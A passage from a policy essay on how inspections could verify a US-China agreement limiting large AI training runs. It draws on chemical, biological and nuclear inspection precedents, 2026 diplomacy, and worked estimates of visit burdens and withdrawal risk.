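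Routine inspections of American plants have gone ahead under this law, probably because they consist mostly of tours and checks of records. A suspected violation would be harder to handle. If an inspector found traces of a nerve agent at an American plant, other members might not trust a result from an American laboratory. The United States would also have little ground to complain if another country adopted the same restriction.

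Similar exceptions would do more damage to an AI agreement. The invented agreement covers 150 American sites and 60 Chinese ones. If each country barred inspectors from 15 data centers that did defense work, inspectors would lose access to 10% of the American sites and 25% of the Chinese ones. A ban on taking computer logs abroad would also force Chinese experts to analyze American logs inside the United States, perhaps on equipment they suspected the Americans had altered.

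The United States therefore consented, but on terms that gave other members less access than the treaty entitled them to. The Senate would probably make the same demands of an AI treaty, and negotiators would do better to settle any exemptions with China beforehand than to let each legislature write its own.

### The protocol that the United States rejected

The United States rejected a plan for biological inspections even though it had already agreed to chemical ones. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspectorate. Negotiators spent more than six years on a protocol that would have added declarations and visits to relevant sites. In July 2001, the American delegation announced that it would not support the draft. It argued that the protocol would do little to catch violators and would put biodefense work and companies' secrets at risk.

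Both complaints can be true, since inspections can be too weak and too intrusive at the same time. Coe and Vaynman describe this trade-off. An inspector who visited a vaccine plant might learn a valuable production method and still be unable to rule out weapons work.

Daley attributes the protocol's failure partly to the difficulty of telling weapons work apart from ordinary biology, and partly to disputes over commercial confidentiality, biodefense and export controls. An AI agreement would raise close equivalents of all three disputes. The United States would probably have been one of the main hosts of visits under the protocol because of its large biotechnology industry and biodefense program, and it would also be one of the main hosts of AI inspections.

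The other negotiators did not complete the protocol without the United States, and the convention still has no standing verification system. A treaty can proceed without many of its smaller members, but this is much harder when the missing country has a large share of what inspectors would check, as the United States does for AI, with 72%.

### Nuclear inspections in Japan, Germany and Canada

An uneven burden has lasted for decades in at least one inspection system, that of the IAEA. By common estimates, Japan, West Germany and Canada together received more than half of the agency's inspection effort in the 1980s. All three had large civilian nuclear industries and no nuclear weapons. The IAEA decided how much to inspect mainly by the amount and type of nuclear material in a country, so its inspectors spent most of their time in countries where few governments expected to find a weapons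 program.

This became hard to defend after the 1991 Gulf War, when inspectors found that Iraq had hidden a large weapons program, some of it close to sites the IAEA was already inspecting. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995) concluded that looking for undeclared facilities was probably more important than making small improvements at declared ones. But the IAEA's members had allowed its budget no real growth since 1985, so any extra day an inspector spent at a Canadian reactor left less time for inspections elsewhere.

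According to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Financing IAEA Verification of the NPT*, the IAEA reduced the burden partly by relying more on regional offices, which let inspectors spend more of their time inspecting, and by cutting optional work such as inspections in the nuclear-weapon states. The regional offices are in Tokyo and Toronto, close to two of the countries that took up so much of its effort.

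The larger change was to let countries earn fewer inspections. A government first signs an Additional Protocol, which gives the IAEA more information and access to more places. The IAEA then studies the whole country, usually for several years. If it concludes that all the nuclear material there is in peaceful use, it can switch to "integrated safeguards", a lighter combination of checks. At some power reactors, it can then check spent fuel once a year instead of every three months. The IAEA made the switch for Japan in 2004, and later for Canada and Germany. Hiroshima for Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2024* counts 74 countries for which the IAEA had reached that conclusion by the end of 2022, 69 of them under integrated safeguards.

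An AI inspectorate could offer the same bargain. For example, it could start by visiting 20% of declared sites each year, then halve the rate for any country that had five years of clean inspections and convincing evidence that it had declared all its large data centers. If both countries qualified, American visits would fall from 30 to 15 a year and Chinese visits from 12 to 6.

The United States might well qualify sooner, because outsiders know much more about where its data centers are. For a time it would then host 15 visits while China hosted 12. American politicians would like that near-equality, but Chinese officials could say that the inspectorate was rewarding their rival for having more public satellite photographs. The inspectorate would need a standard of proof that a more secretive country could realistically meet.

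The three nuclear hosts also had reasons to cooperate that the United States and China would lack. They were American allies, and a refusal by West Germany or Japan would have raised fears that the country wanted a bomb. Accepting inspections also helped them obtain nuclear fuel and equipment from abroad. Their experience is good evidence that rich industrial countries can tolerate frequent inspections, but weaker evidence that a superpower would tolerate them on behalf of its main rival.

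### Iran after the American withdrawal

Under its 2015 nuclear deal with the United States and five other powers, Iran accepted unusually heavy inspections in exchange for relief from sanctions. The exchange was lopsided by design, since Iran hosted the extra inspectors and the other parties mainly provided economic benefits.

The 2015 Iran nuclear deal was reached despite weak support in Washington. President Barack Obama did not submit it to the Senate as a treaty, and majorities in both houses of Congress opposed it. In May 2018, President Donald Trump withdrew from it without needing a vote in Congress and restored US sanctions.

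Iran allowed most of the extra inspections for nearly three more years, perhaps hoping that the sanctions relief would return, and stopped them in February 2021. The IAEA could still inspect under Iran's older safeguards agreement, which did not depend on the deal. Those inspections broke down too after Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 and Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA.

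An AI agreement would be fragile in the same way if a host accepted inspectors in return for something the other side could easily take back. Suppose China opened its data centers in exchange for advanced chips. A new American president could cancel the export licenses in a day, and Beijing would then have little reason to keep admitting inspectors. Washington would have a similar problem if it opened American sites mainly to learn about Chinese ones, because China could refuse entry at any time.

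The older agreement in Iran did provide some extra time. Negotiators could copy this by putting modest duties, such as declaring data centers and keeping records, in a treaty with many members, and leaving the more intrusive visits to a separate deal between the United States and China. If that deal collapsed in a dispute over sanctions, the declarations might continue, but the treaty may not survive a war.

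### Who decides that verification is good enough

Legislators who dislike an agreement can say that its inspections are too weak, and they will always have some evidence. The Office of Technology Assessment observed that nuclear inspectors may be able to prove a violation but can never conclusively prove compliance.

Daley uses Gallagher's history of nuclear verification to argue that "adequate" verification is a political settlement. The 1963 dispute over whether to allow three inspections or seven is an example. Technical evidence can narrow the range of reasonable answers, but opponents can always ask for more certainty.

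Daley expects an agreement on large training runs to cause arguments over how big a secret run inspectors must be able to detect, how reliably and how quickly. People would also disagree about how to count a run divided among several sites, and about when better algorithms had made the limit obsolete. Some of these objections would identify real defects, while others would be technical pretexts from people who wanted the agreement to fail.

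Inspectors can be less certain about large sites. The Office of Technology Assessment reported that the IAEA's usual accounting methods appeared unable to detect, with high confidence, the loss of one bomb's worth of plutonium a year from a plant that reprocessed much more than about 100 tons of spent fuel. At a plant that size, a small percentage error amounts to a lot of plutonium.

Suppose inspectors can account for 99% of a site's chip-hours, and a forbidden run needs 2 million chip-hours. At a site with 10,000 chips, the other 1% is 72,000 chip-hours a month, far too few for such a run. At a site with a million chips, it is 7.2 million, enough for three runs. Because the largest known sites are American, Chinese skeptics could more easily argue that the United States might hide a run this way than Americans could argue the same about China. Americans would have more reason to worry about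 sites that China had not declared.

American demands for more certainty about China could also increase the burden on the United States. The table again uses the invented agreement and assumes equal coverage in both countries, with no site visited twice in a year.

| Required chance of visiting a violating site within a year | Visits in China | Visits in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 12 | 30 |
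| 50% | 30 | 75 |
| 90% | 54 | 135 |
| 100% | 60 | 150 |

Every two extra visits to China would bring five more to the United States. A senator might refuse to vote for the agreement unless inspectors had a 90% chance of reaching a Chinese violator. Under equal coverage, meeting that demand would require American companies to host 135 visits a year instead of 30, and the companies might then turn against the agreement. People who thought it too weak and people who thought it too intrusive could both vote against it, although no single change would satisfy both groups.

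One remedy is to agree on how to test the verification methods before anyone votes on them. Daley proposes that both sides agree in advance on what kind of cheater the tests should assume, disclose who pays for the tests and let independent teams repeat the results. Some findings would have to stay secret, so a panel that both governments trusted would publish only its conclusions and the range of uncertainty. Legislators could still reject the agreement, but they would find it harder to invent a technical objection at the last minute.

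One nuclear precedent is the international Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing methods later used in the verification system of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Daley considers this far too slow for AI and suggests short rounds of testing that scientists could begin unofficially. Another precedent is the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. In 1974 the two governments had signed a treaty limiting the size of underground tests, but American doubts about verifying it helped delay ratification until 1990.

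Early work of this kind has begun for AI. According to Amodo, the startup Lucid Computing is testing verification methods on H100 servers while a red team tries to defeat them. The government funds the red team, which controls the test plan and publishes both failures and successes. This should make the results more credible than a company's own claims. But a few racks of servers are far smaller than a data center with a million chips, and Chinese officials would probably want their own red team.

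### What Washington and Beijing have agreed so far

In September 2026, Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed to set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for alerting each other to AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are almost identical, except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, and China calls it AI.

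Describing the American aims on 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control of the technology, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). These are useful subjects, but they involve no inspections, because each government can describe its testing methods without letting foreigners into its data centers.

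Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, at a summit of Pacific economies. Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety and for AI to remain under human control, according to the Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. Such an agreement would be very hard to verify by counting chips, because a military system that acts alone and one that waits for an officer's approval could run on the same hardware.

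On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump also told the summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, or anything meant to "control or stifle" it (News, *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China*, 2026). This seems to rule out an international inspectorate like the OPCW while he holds that view. It might leave room for a direct deal with China, but Trump has been just as hostile to slowing AI at home. In September he called efforts to slow it a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States (The Korea Times, *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China*, 2026).

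American AI companies have been more open to outside checks than President Trump has. In July 2026, leading figures from all the major developers asked the US government to support work on tools for pacing AI development, according to Amodo. In September, Anthropic committed to hosting outside evaluators inside the company, and OpenAI promised to do the same. Later that month, Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord that provides for internal controls and external auditors, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

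These promises could make consent easier. A company that already works with outside evaluators has staff who can answer their questions and rules for protecting secrets, so it may fear inspectors less. But an American company can choose an evaluator it trusts and end a voluntary arrangement, and it could do neither with an inspection team that included Chinese experts. Nor does an auditor who reports to an American board give Beijing any assurance.

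The companies' support could make China more suspicious. In a September essay, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for both a global slowdown and continued restrictions on sales of advanced chips to China. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, called this "fearmongering", and the state-run Global Times described the essay as a plan to contain China. The Insider's *Китай обвинил ИИ-компании США в разжигании конфронтации*, citing the Washington Post, reports that Beijing's skepticism and Trump's opposition made a strict international agreement unlikely.

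China's public position leaves more room for monitoring than its reaction to Amodei suggests. In the summer of 2026, Xi called for laws, "technological monitoring" and emergency response systems to keep AI under control, according to the Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. But in August, a foreign ministry spokesperson asked all parties to respect every country's "digital sovereignty", as reported in Xinhua's *China opposes camp-based confrontation on AI* (2026). Neither statement mentions foreign inspectors. Xi may have meant monitoring that each government does for itself, and Beijing could cite digital sovereignty to refuse anything more.

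China's legislature would almost certainly approve an agreement that Xi signed. The country's security services could be a bigger obstacle. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, warned in September that AI in the hands of hostile forces could threaten China's political security and its critical information infrastructure. He was not writing about inspections, but a ministry with that outlook would probably want strict limits on what American experts could see.

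Suspicion of spies could cause as much trouble in Washington. Nvidia's chief executive resigned in November after a scandal involving an alleged Chinese spy, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. China's foreign ministry called the spying accusations groundless. Whether or not they are true, few members of Congress would want to defend letting Chinese inspectors into data centers that use Nvidia's chips after such a scandal.

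Chip controls remain the main dispute. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department issued new limits on remote access to advanced chips, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. At the meeting, Trump told Xi that the two countries would never have a problem as long as they were both in charge. The leaders expected to meet again in Miami in December. Good personal relations could help them sign an agreement, but one that depended on those relations might not outlast Trump's term, which ends in January 2029.

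### Two governments or many

An agreement between two governments is simpler to negotiate than one among 22. The two would have to agree on only one definition of adequate verification, and each could respond directly if the other broke the rules. No small country could hold up the talks to win an unrelated concession. Since the United States and China have 82% of the world's AI compute, a deal between them would cover most of what inspectors need to see.

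Daley presents his two-country agreement as a simplification, because a real one would need help from other countries that host chips and cloud services. The 18% of compute outside the United States and China is enough for many forbidden runs. The two countries could sign first and bring in the others later by offering them access to chips, though countries that had no part in writing the rules might resist them.

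The greater weakness of a two-country agreement is that either government can end it alone. Suppose each has a 5% chance of leaving in any year. The chance that both are still members after five years is:

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60%

After ten years, the chance that both countries would still be members falls to about 36%. Adding 20 small countries would not improve these odds by itself, because the agreement would lose most of its purpose if either of the two large hosts left. A wider membership would help only if it gave them a stronger reason to stay, for example because other members would stop trading chips with a country that left. If that lowered each government's yearly chance of leaving to 2%, the chance that both would still be members after five years would rise to about 82%.

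The lopsided burden affects which country is more likely to leave. In the hypothetical agreement without a cap, inspectors would make 30 visits a year in the United States and 12 in China. A country that withdrew would escape the visits at home but lose the findings from those in the other country. Judged by visits alone, the United States would gain more from leaving. To stay, its leaders would have to believe that the findings from 12 visits in China outweighed the burden of 30 at home, and keep believing it after every leak or disputed finding.

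Neither country's signature would bind its future leaders completely. Senate approval makes a treaty harder to create, but it did not stop Trump from withdrawing from the INF Treaty in 2019. A Chinese leader would face even fewer formal obstacles to withdrawing from an agreement.

A range of responses could keep one dispute from ending the whole agreement. If one country refused an inspection, Daley would have the other first demand closer inspection or suspend some market access. A country that refused a visit to one data center might have to accept two extra visits elsewhere, while both governments kept admitting inspectors to the remaining sites. That could prevent a repeat of New START, where one refusal led to another.

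Negotiators could also require long notice before withdrawal. The CWC and the NPT require about three months, and a forbidden training run could take just as long. A government that started the run on the day it left would then have a finished model six months after giving notice. With a year's notice, and inspectors on site until the last day, the other side would have 15 months to prepare or to change the departing government's mind. A government ready to break the agreement might also ignore the notice period, but its refusal to admit inspectors would warn the other side.
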